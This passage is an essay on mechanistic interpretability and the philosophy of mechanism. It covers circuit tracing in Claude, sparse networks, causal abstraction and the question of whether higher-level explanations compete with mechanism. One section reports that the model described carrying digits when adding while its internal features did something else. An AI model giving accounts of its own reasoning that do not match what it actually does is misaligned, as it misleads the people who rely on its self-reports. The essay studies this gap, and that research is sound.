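In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, the model correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph included a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct route that skipped Texas.

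The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Claude uses an intermediate step for the state, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't explain the switch to Sacramento.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

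The graph for 36 + 59 shows two main routes to the answer. One route estimates the size of the sum. Features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other route uses only the last digits. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and the other ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

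The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs an intermediate step like this. Before the bending rule, a feature simply adds up what it receives. Let *g*(*a*, *b*) be its total when the two numbers are *a* and *b*, and suppose each number makes its own separate contribution. Then

*g*(1, 4) + *g*(2, 3) = *g*(1, 3) + *g*(2, 4)

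because both sides contain the same four contributions. A feature for "the sum is 5" should have a positive total for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But then at least one total on the right must be positive too, so the feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. The model therefore can't recognise a sum in a single step.

Interventions mostly supported the graph. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit route and left the estimate of size almost unchanged. The model then answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit but added 9 to 9. But suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

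When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. But the graph for this longer conversation showed the same features as before, which estimate the sum and find its last digit instead of carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Researchers therefore still need to examine the model's parts, even when it explains its method fluently.

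The same last-digit feature was active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one academic citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and the year before the journal began ended in 9, so the publication year had to end in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore has the same function in very different contexts, though Lindsey and colleagues don't yet know how the model detects that each one requires addition.

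### How often the graphs helped

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even the successful examples they published capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because they chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, the estimate doesn't mean they can explain 25% of Claude's behaviour.

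One success concerns how a model writes rhyming couplets. Before it wrote the second line, features for possible rhymes were active, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". Suppressing those features changed how the line was likely to end. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model wrote the other poems without planning or the transcoder missed the relevant features.

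A medical example was less clear. A man reported tiredness, mild breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure and for a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, but the blockage features received only weak input from the reported symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

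Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, which can be useful even if it can't reveal everything. They regard their examples as proof that particular mechanisms exist in particular contexts. That seems fair for the Texas experiment, but the method could easily miss other mechanisms, so failing to find one is poor evidence that the model never uses it.

### Training networks with fewer connections

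Another approach is to train a network that is easier to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, November 2025) describes transformers trained so that most of their weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so there are far fewer routes to trace. The researchers designed simple tasks and, for each one, removed every part of the network that the task didn't need.

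One task was to finish a piece of Python code with the right quotation mark. Text that opens with a single or double mark has to close with the same kind. In the circuit for this task, one internal signal shows that a quotation mark has appeared and another shows which kind it was. Attention copies the kind to the end of the text, and the network outputs a matching mark. The parts belong to the network itself, so this explanation needs no separate replacement model.

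At a given size, forcing more weights to zero makes a network easier to explain but less capable. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but the OpenAI researchers hadn't managed to keep networks understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while ordinary language models have billions. Explaining a specially trained network also doesn't explain the models people already use. To address this, the researchers report early results on linking a sparse network to an ordinary one, so that the sparse network can help explain the ordinary one.

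### Unspoken words inside Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.), which covers many tasks but explains each one in less detail. Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal representations of words that a model could output but hasn't, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but also in other Anthropic models.

For a given layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change in the model's activity would alter the scores of the tokens it might output, either immediately or later. They averaged these effects over many positions in 1,000 texts, which removes most of what is specific to any one text. The result gives every token in the vocabulary a direction in the layer's activity. Researchers can then list the tokens whose directions best match the current activity. The team calls this method the Jacobian lens,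 after the table of rates of change that it averages.

For example, they gave the model "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped activity along the spider direction for activity along the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

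The model can also use the same direction for several purposes. When the researchers swapped France for China, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. They tried 192 such swaps with countries, months, animals and number words. The expected answer ranked first in 76 cases, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

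Typically about 25 of these directions are active at once, and together they explain at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activity. But they seem to matter much more for reasoning than that share suggests. In one test, the researchers split the representation of an intermediate concept into a small part that lies along a few of these directions and a much larger remainder. Swapping the small part changed the model's answer as expected on 61% of prompts, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the small part in later layers, swapping the remainder worked on 6% of prompts.

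Other tasks hardly depended on these directions. When the researchers asked the model to name the language of a Spanish passage, a swap from Spanish to French changed its answer. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the swap changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The information about Spanish that it used for writing must have been somewhere else.

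Removing the strongest of these directions also affected tasks unevenly. With the heaviest removal, the model's accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, while its scores for classifying sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions barely changed.

Gurnee and colleagues call this set of directions a "global workspace", a term from a theory of how the brain makes information widely available. They test what the representations do in the model and take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

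The results are incomplete as explanations in terms of parts. The swap from spider to ant shows that the model uses an intermediate concept, but not how it gets from "webs" to "spider" or from "spider" to 8. The researchers don't know what causes a concept to enter the workspace. The lens also works poorly for ideas that take more than one token to name. The researchers propose an extension for these, which they think they can improve. A list containing "spider" and "legs" doesn't show how the model connects them. Other lists make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether those contain noise or ideas they have failed to recognise.

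### What remains unexplained

The percentages in these studies measure different things, so they can't be combined into one figure for how much of a model people understand. The 95% for the addition network refers to variation in its scores, and the 50% for the 18-layer model refers to matching tokens. The 10% for the workspace refers to variation in activity, which the experiments suggest is a poor guide to how much a part contributes to the model's answers.

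A replacement model can score highly and still behave very differently from the original. If it matched the original on 99% of tokens, and each mismatch were independent of the others, it would reproduce a whole 100-token answer only about 37% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues also found that errors can build up from one layer to the next. Their correction terms prevent this for a single prompt, but nobody can interpret these terms. They show where an explanation is missing and how large the gap is.

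The graphs also don't explain attention. They copy it from the original model, so they show what happens to information after it moves between words, but not why the model moved it. When the model completed an invented acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the graph gave the word "National" very little influence. The researchers suspect that the word mainly affected attention, where the graph would not show its effect. They defend copying attention as a standard way to divide the problem, since others can study separately why it goes where it does.

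Each graph also describes only one prompt. Nanda and colleagues could check all 12,769 possible inputs to the addition network, but nobody can check every possible input to a language model. Ameisen and colleagues have tried to find connections between features that hold for every prompt. This is difficult because millions of features write to a shared channel, so many pairs appear strongly connected even though they are never active together and the connection has no effect. By studying only the features active in a narrow set of prompts, they found how the model adds small numbers in general. They also tried giving more weight to pairs that are often active together, which made the connections easier to interpret but works poorly for features that suppress one another.

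Kowalska and Kwaśnicka conclude in their survey that most research in this field addresses "only fragments" of the goal of reverse-engineering a network. Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a post about its 2025 studies, that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". The workspace study has since added a broad result, but it describes a small part of the model's activity and leaves most of the steps between its concepts unexplained.

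A good explanation can leave out details. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world and of little use. They say this about their own project, a theory of how training works, but it applies to circuits too. We understand a toilet cistern without tracking every drop of water, and we have good reason to think the individual drops don't matter. Nanda and colleagues could similarly justify leaving parts of the small network out of their explanation, because the network performed better without them. Researchers can't yet do the same for a large language model, and when a replacement model outputs a different token from the original, what it left out mattered.

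## Is a network without one correct set of parts still a mechanism?

A network might have many sets of parts that explain it equally well, or none that helps anyone understand it. Whether such a network is still a mechanism depends on whether we use the word in its causal or its explanatory sense. Some networks do turn out to have parts that explain them. The network that multiplies modulo 113 seemed very hard to explain until researchers arranged its numbers by exponent. Cases like this suggest, but don't prove, that every network has a correct set of parts that researchers will find if they keep looking.

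### Systems that come apart

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if its components interact strongly within groups and weakly between them. He used the example of heat in a building. Suppose a thick wall separates two rooms, and a thin partition divides each room into two equal cubicles. The cubicles in one room start at 24 and 16 degrees, and those in the other at 12 and 8. The rooms soon settle at their averages, 20 and 10 degrees, and over many hours both drift towards 15. We can study the fast changes in one room while ignoring the other, and we need only the two averages to study the slow change.

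Simon expected complex systems in nature to be like this because complicated things are easier to build from smaller pieces that are already stable. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together rather than assembling it from stable pieces, so Simon's reason doesn't obviously apply.

If a trained network is nearly decomposable, researchers should be able to find groups of components and study each group separately. The addition network comes close to this, since most of its neurons work with a single frequency and the network adds up the scores from the different frequencies.

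*Discovering Complexity* (1993), by the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, examines how biologists search for mechanisms. Biologists typically divide a job into smaller tasks, then try to find the part that does each task, a step called localisation. This works well for a toilet cistern but fails in a highly integrated system, where what each component does depends so much on the others that none has a recognisable task of its own. Bechtel and Richardson discussed early neural networks as systems of this kind. If today's networks are also like this, disabling one component should usually disturb many abilities slightly instead of removing one.

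Localisation can also fail with one set of parts and succeed with another. In the layer that stored fur, wheels and leaves in two neurons, neither neuron represented just one of these features, but each of three directions did.

### How many features does a network have?

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions, but which directions they find depends partly on the settings they choose, such as the number of features the autoencoder can use.

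Suppose pictures of cats make two neurons output (0.96, 0.28), and pictures of dogs make them output (0.96, −0.28). If the autoencoder has room for only one feature, its best arrow is (1, 0), which we might label "fur". With the same penalty as before (*λ* = 0.1), the loss is about 0.17 per picture. If it has room for two, it can use one arrow for cats and another for dogs, which lowers the loss to about 0.10. The network is the same in both cases, but "fur" has split into "cat fur" and "dog fur".

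This is called feature splitting. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to choose between the longer and shorter lists and often treat this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true one.

When a feature splits, both lists can still be accurate. Cat fur and dog fur are both fur, so the lists differ only in their level of detail, like a map of countries and a map of counties. It's more of a problem if two explanations contradict each other.

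### 45,543 readings of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictory explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), outputting 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1.

They ran every possible circuit in this network on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

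One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, each 0 or 1, so that it outputs 0, 1 or 2. If we count any output above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR, because it is on when at least one input is 1. If we count only outputs above 1.5 as "on", it computes AND, because it is on only when both inputs are 1.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, choosing an algorithm and then searching for it in the network. There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, or only the second. They tested two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the neurons. Both algorithms matched perfectly, even when the researchers intervened on the network.

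No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits count as different even if the only difference is an extra, harmless neuron. Some of the variety may also come from the networks' spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

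Choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron. They accept that large language models might behave differently from toy networks, but think somebody would have to show why.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

The intervention test that both XOR algorithms passed comes from a theory called causal abstraction. Roughly, an algorithm describes a network if matched interventions on the two always give matched results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write a condition equivalent to

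*τ*(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, *ω*(*i*))

*L* is the network and *H* is the algorithm. "Run" gives the values of all the variables after an intervention. The intervention on the network is *i*, the matching intervention on the algorithm is *ω*(*i*), and *τ* translates the network's state into the algorithm's. The condition must hold for every *i* that *ω* covers.

They illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of pictures and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the pictures match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second does, and compares the results.

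Here is a simplified version of their network for this task. Each of the four inputs is 0 or 1, and the first layer computes

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

The later layers output "yes" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ equals *h*₃ + *h*₄, and "no" otherwise. The neurons *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both zero exactly when the first pair matches, so together they correspond to the algorithm's first check.

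Given 1, 1, 1, 1, the network answers "yes". Given 1, 0, 1, 1, it answers "no", and *h*₁ is 1. If we run the first input again but copy in the values of *h*₁ and *h*₂ from the second, the network answers "no". The algorithm also answers "no" if we change the result of its first check to "doesn't match" and leave the second alone. The network gives the same answer as the algorithm for all 256 possible pairs of inputs in this experiment. The same is true for the second check.

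The parts of a trained network are harder to identify. Geiger and colleagues recount that researchers trained a network on this task and couldn't match the algorithm to groups of neurons. They succeeded after rotating a layer's coordinates, so that each check corresponded to directions in the layer's activation space instead of to neurons.

### When every algorithm fits

Rotation is a modest kind of translation. If we allow any translation at all, the test stops being informative.

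A network could memorise the 16 answers. Its middle layer would hold one number, 8*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ + 2*x*₃ + *x*₄, and the later layers would look up the answer for that number. The network would never check whether a pair matches, but we could still translate the number into four facts: whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and the values of *x*₁ and *x*₃.

For the input 1, 1, 0, 0, the number is 12 and the output is "yes". If we change the first fact to "doesn't match" and keep the other three, the input that fits is 1, 0, 0, 0, so the translation replaces 12 with 8. The network looks up 8 and outputs "no", as the algorithm would. This works for every input, so the memorising network passes the test.

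If we change only the translation, it also passes for a different algorithm, which compares *x*₁ with *x*₃ and *x*₂ with *x*₄. This algorithm gives the same 16 answers, because both algorithms output "yes" when the number of 1s is even.

Changing a single answer distinguished the one-weight learner from its table. The translation hides a similar difference here, because a change that appears to affect only one fact replaces the network's whole stored number.

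Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. With no restriction on the translation, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it, under five conditions:

- It must be possible to list the inputs, though the list may be endless.
- Different inputs must produce different states in every layer.
- Every layer must have some state that leads to each possible output.
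- The network must have enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network must solve the task.

Because every input leaves the network in a different state, a translation can recover the input from that state. An intervention mixes values from two inputs, often giving a combination that no real input produces. The translation can map that combination to any state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires.

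John Searle raised this worry in 1992, arguing that if an object runs a computation whenever some mapping exists from the computation to the object's physical states, then the wall behind him was running a word processor. A common reply was that the mapping must also preserve the causal relations between parts. Geiger and colleagues see Sutter's theorem as a stronger version of Searle's argument, because it applies even when the mapping meets that requirement.

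Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such translations can be learned in practice. They gave language models with 31 million to 410 million weights sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should complete the sentence with "Juana". The algorithm checks which person is giving, then names the other. With a flexible translation, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, which still had random weights. The translation was itself a trained neural network, and it had presumably learned to do the task that the models couldn't.

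### Which restrictions help

One remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations, which can't act as a lookup table in the same way. In the same experiment, linear translations came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their success roughly followed the model's progress at the task. This suggests the translations were finding something the model had learned. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear translations. Some small networks also store information in ways that no linear translation can recover, so researchers who use only linear translations could miss real parts.

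We can also test the translation on new inputs. When the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, the flexible translation mostly failed. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three further safeguards: using separate groups of components for separate steps, checking that whatever the explanation leaves out has no influence, and intervening on several steps at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but don't remove it.

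Even linear translations can mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features*. In a simplified version of their example, a neuron *g* is −1 after "man" and 1 after "woman", but connects to nothing. Another neuron, *v*, is −1 after both words, and makes the next verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. We can translate the layer linearly by describing it with *g* and *d* = *v* − *g*. For "man", *d* is 0. If we change *g* from −1 to 1 and keep *d* at 0, translating back gives *v* = *d* + *g* = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The network seems to use the subject's gender to decide whether the verb is plural, although *g* affects nothing.

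They found the same false connection in a real language model. They then studied how Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, adds two-digit numbers. A linear translation seemed to locate the step of carrying the 1, and intervening there changed the tens digit as expected. But when they removed the two directions involved, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use those directions to add, though not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

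### One right answer, several, or none

These results are compatible with several views about a network's parts, including the assumption many researchers make that one true decomposition exists. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), quoted by Williams and colleagues, describes the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints". The multiplication network supports this assumption, since one way of arranging the numbers was clearly better than another. Finding many explanations doesn't refute it, because Sutter's experiments show that a false explanation can pass a weak test. Better tests might eliminate most of the 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network.

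Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a mechanism must have one correct set of parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real parts of an animal, and a cell can be a component of one mechanism while containing another. Similarly, the best way to divide a network into parts may depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs, detect deception or understand how it handles new cases. This is a good answer to feature splitting, but a less convincing one to Méloux and colleagues, who kept the purpose the same and still found explanations that contradicted each other.

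Geiger and colleagues offer a way to choose between some of these algorithms. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that passes the intervention test, but they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new cases. Suppose we give both networks for the pairs task the input 2, 2, 1, 0. The network that compares the pairs correctly answers "no", but the memorising network has no entry for the number 26. The algorithm that checks each pair therefore explains the first network better than the second, even though it matched both on the original inputs.

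In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that researchers should study networks as life scientists study organisms. Researchers would coordinate many methods to find out how the whole system is organised, instead of explaining it piece by piece. On this view, they shouldn't expect a single test to identify the parts. The carrying experiment is a small example, because one explanation passed the intervention test, but removing the directions raised doubts about it.

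Some networks may also have no useful decomposition. Their behaviour might depend on so many small interactions that any accurate account would be nearly as complicated as the network itself. Méloux and colleagues suggest that interpretability may have fundamental limits, partly because the search for circuits is so hard. But to show that a particular network has no useful decomposition, someone would have to rule out every possible one, including those nobody has thought of.

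### Does a mechanism need unique parts?

A network without one correct set of parts is still a mechanism in the causal sense, because having many descriptions of a system doesn't introduce a cause outside its parts and their rules. The XOR network has 18 weights connecting its neurons, and each neuron does the same arithmetic whichever of the 45,543 interpretations we prefer. Jamie Simon and colleagues argue that nothing about the learning process is hidden, and that trained networks are hard to understand because they are complex.

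A network can be mechanistic in the explanatory sense even if more than one explanation in terms of parts is possible. If it contains two circuits that can each do the same job, a complete explanation should mention both, just as an account of how people leave a building with two staircases should mention both staircases. If two explanations differ only in detail, we can use either.

But an explanation has to depend on the network. If a translation is flexible enough to make any algorithm fit, the match is due to that flexibility and gives us no reason to call the network mechanistic in the explanatory sense.

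A network with no useful decomposition would be a harder case. We could still list its neurons, what each computes and how they connect, and this list would meet the loose definition of a mechanism that many philosophers accept. But for a large language model, nobody could use the list to understand why the model gave a particular answer, so it would be reasonable to say that such behaviour isn't mechanistic in the explanatory sense. Some behaviours of a model could also be mechanistic in this sense while others aren't, since a model might add numbers using a few identifiable features but write stories in a way that nobody can break into steps.

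## Do explanations by goals or training compete with the mechanism?

People often explain what a machine does without mentioning its parts. They might say that a chess program moved its queen because it wanted to keep the piece, or that a chatbot apologises a lot because its training rewarded politeness. If such an explanation is better than one about transistors, the machine may seem to be more than its mechanism. Being more than its mechanism would matter for the causal sense of "mechanistic", but whether the explanations compete is a question about the explanatory sense.

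### A square peg and a round hole

Lugg's *Putnam on reductionism* discusses an example the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1973. A rigid board has a square hole one inch wide and a round hole one inch across. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. Geometry explains why. The peg measures about 1.4 inches from corner to corner, so its corners hit the board.

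In principle, a physicist could also list every particle in the peg and the board and calculate that the peg won't go through. Putnam accepted that the calculation would give the right answer but denied that it would explain anything, because an explanation has to bring out the relevant facts instead of burying them in irrelevant ones. The calculation applies only to that peg, whereas the geometry applies to pegs of oak, steel or glass.

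Lugg replies that we could call the calculation an explanation, just not a revealing one. He adds that reducing a higher-level science to physics only requires deducing its laws from physics, even if the deduction isn't illuminating. Whoever is right about the word "explanation", every particle in the peg obeys physics, and nobody thinks the geometry makes the peg more than a piece of wood. So a better explanation at a higher level doesn't show that a computer is non-mechanistic in the causal sense.

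### Three ways to predict a chess move

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can study a computing system: what it computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that carries out the procedure. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, using a chess computer as an example, described three similar ways of predicting what something will do, which he called stances. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and goals, and ask what it would be rational for it to do.

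A simple chess program might give a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It scores a position by subtracting the opponent's total from its own. If it can give checkmate, it does. Otherwise, it finds the opponent's reply to each possible move that would leave it with the lowest score, and it plays the move for which this score is highest.

Suppose the sides are level and a bishop is attacking the program's queen. The program can move the queen to safety, which leaves the score at 0. Or it can capture an unprotected knight with a rook, but then the opponent takes the queen and the score is 3 − 9 = −6. The first score is higher, so the program moves the queen.

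Someone who assumes the program wants to protect its queen can predict this immediately, without knowing anything about the software. Someone who knows the algorithm can predict it by doing the calculations. An engineer with a circuit diagram and the chip's complete state could predict it too, by working out how a vast number of transistors will switch.

Predicting the program's moves from its goal is the easiest method and the most likely to go wrong. If we say that its goal is to protect its queen, we will fail to predict that it gives checkmate even when this leaves the queen under attack. Saying that it wants to win, and that protecting the queen is usually a means to that, explains the checkmate but not what the program does when its queen is trapped and will be lost whatever it plays. Suppose that in this position a pawn can check the enemy king, and the only legal reply is to capture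 the pawn. The program looks only one reply ahead, so it scores the pawn check at −1 and every other move at −9. It gives up the pawn, and on its next turn the queen is still trapped, so it loses 10 points instead of 9. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect. We wouldn't predict it from the goal of winning, because a sensible player with that goal would accept the loss of the queen and keep the pawn.

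The algorithm is a poor guide to the program's moves when the hardware is faulty. The queen's value, 9, is 1001 in binary. If a fault changes the first digit, the chip stores 0001, which is 1. Capturing the knight now scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the program takes the knight and loses its queen. The engineer who works through the transistors would predict this move as well.

She would always predict correctly, but her list of voltages is a poor explanation. It doesn't show that the same program on another make of chip would play the same moves through a completely different pattern of switching. Jonas and Kording had data of this kind for a whole processor, but they couldn't learn from it how the chip adds.

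Dennett recalled hearing a chess programmer complain that a rival's program thought it should get its queen out early. That description was useful for predicting the program's moves, though nothing in its code stated such an aim. Our simple program doesn't contain an instruction to protect the queen either. It tends to do so because its code scores the queen at 9 and searches through possible replies. This mechanism explains why the goal of protecting the queen is a good guide to the program's moves and why predictions based on it sometimes fail.

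### If the transistors do all the work

Philosophers have an argument that higher-level causes have nothing left to do. It usually concerns the mind and the brain, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* considers whether it also applies to explanations, and to sciences such as biology, geology and economics. For the chess program, it goes like this:

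1. The state of the transistors is enough to bring about the move.
2. The goal of protecting the queen isn't identical to that state, because another chip could have the same goal.
3. If one thing is enough to bring about an effect, nothing else is also a cause of it, except in unusual cases such as two assassins whose bullets arrive together.
4. So the goal doesn't cause the move.

This question matters more for people than for computers. If our minds don't cause what we do, it is hard to see how anyone could hold us responsible for our actions, or how our beliefs and desires could explain them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*.

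In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning neither too specific nor too general. *Proportionality* (2021) retells his example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. Sophie sees a scarlet target and pecks. According to Yablo, the target's being red, not its being scarlet, caused the peck, because she would also have pecked at any other shade of red.

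According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, one cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have happened with the first and without the second. Red screens off scarlet because Sophie would still have pecked a target that was red but not scarlet. Similarly, the chess program's goal screens off the exact pattern of transistors because a different chip running the same program would still have moved the queen. On Yablo's view, the goal is therefore the better candidate for the cause.

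The philosopher James Woodward defines causes using interventions. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, while holding other relevant things fixed, would change the second. If a programmer changes the queen's value from 9 to 1, the program abandons its queen, so the value is a cause of the move. In his earlier work, Woodward also preferred descriptions of a cause that leave out differences with no effect on the outcome, a principle called proportionality. This counts against describing the cause as an exact transistor pattern, since many patterns lead to the same move. Woodward now holds that proportionality allows less detailed descriptions but no longer thinks it requires them.

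Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, relies instead on what he calls conditional irrelevance. Once we know that the program scored its two moves at 0 and −6, also knowing the voltages doesn't help us predict which it will play. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on his account, allows this irrelevance to be partial. For example, if a chess program scores positions with a neural network and two moves are almost tied, another type of chip may round the numbers differently and reverse their order. The hardware then matters even to someone who only wants to know the move.

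Critics think proportionality can lead to absurdly general causes. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that interventionist accounts recommend explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are almost uninformative. Sophie would presumably also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated part of her brain. The most general cause is therefore "a red target, or food, or a tickle, or an electric current", which is a worse explanation than "a red target". One response is to allow only reasonably natural properties as causes, but this requires a way to decide which properties are natural.

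Proportionality also doesn't defeat every version of the exclusion argument. Even if the transistors' exact state is too specific to be *the* cause, it is still enough to produce the move, so a critic can say that the goal contributes nothing. To answer this, we have to reject the third step, and in the case of a computer there is good reason to. The assassins are independent, since either could have fired without the other. But the program's goal depends on its transistors, which store the number 9 and carry out the search, so nobody could remove the goal and leave every transistor as it was. The goal isn't a separate cause. Mentioning it describes what the transistors do in less detail, and gives us no reason to think that anything besides the parts and their rules is involved.

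### Explaining a queen's value by its history

A programmer typed the queen's value, 9, into the simple chess program. In a program that learns, that value comes from training, which adds another kind of explanation.

Take the learning rule for the machine with a single weight, and use it to predict the results of chess games. Let *x* be 1 if the program has a queen and its opponent doesn't, and −1 if it is the other way round. Let *y* be 1 if the program goes on to win and −1 if it loses. The machine predicts *wx*, and *w* starts at 0. If the program is without its queen and loses, the new weight is

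0 − 0.1(0 − (−1))(−1) = 0.1

Every further game like this brings the weight closer to 1, while a game in which the side without a queen wins pushes it down. If the side without a queen loses nine games out of ten, the weight settles near 0.8. The same machine could instead train on losing chess, a variant in which players try to get rid of all their pieces. If the side without a queen wins nine of those games out of ten, the weight ends up near −0.8.

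The weight explains why the program protects its queen today, and the training history explains why the weight is 0.8 and not −0.8. Biologists make the same distinction. A mountain hare is white in winter because its winter hairs contain hardly any pigment, and also because predators caught more of the hares that stood out against the snow. Ernst Mayr called these proximate and ultimate causes, and they don't compete. The two explanations of the network don't compete either, because the past affects what happens next only through the present state, as McCulloch and Pitts pointed out.

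If an engineer typed in 0.8, the program would play the same moves, but the explanation that training had favoured protecting the queen would be false. So we can't always tell from the finished machine whether an explanation by training is true.

The comparison with evolution is limited because natural selection works on a population of varied animals, whereas gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single network. Both, though, produce some traits as by-products. Selection favoured blood that carries oxygen, and blood is red only because of the molecule that carries the oxygen. Similarly, a learning program that looks one reply ahead may throw away pawns when its queen is trapped, even if nothing in training favoured this.

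We can often test such claims about a network by changing what it is taught and training it again. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers can measure, repeat and manipulate a language model's training history, which they can't do with a brain. Retraining the largest models would cost a great deal, so researchers mostly test explanations by training smaller ones.

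### Understanding the recipe or the result

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that for now we understand networks best through how they learn. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand every line. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend concentrating on the architecture (how the network's parts connect), the training objective and the learning rule. They suggest that neuroscientists do the same with the brain.

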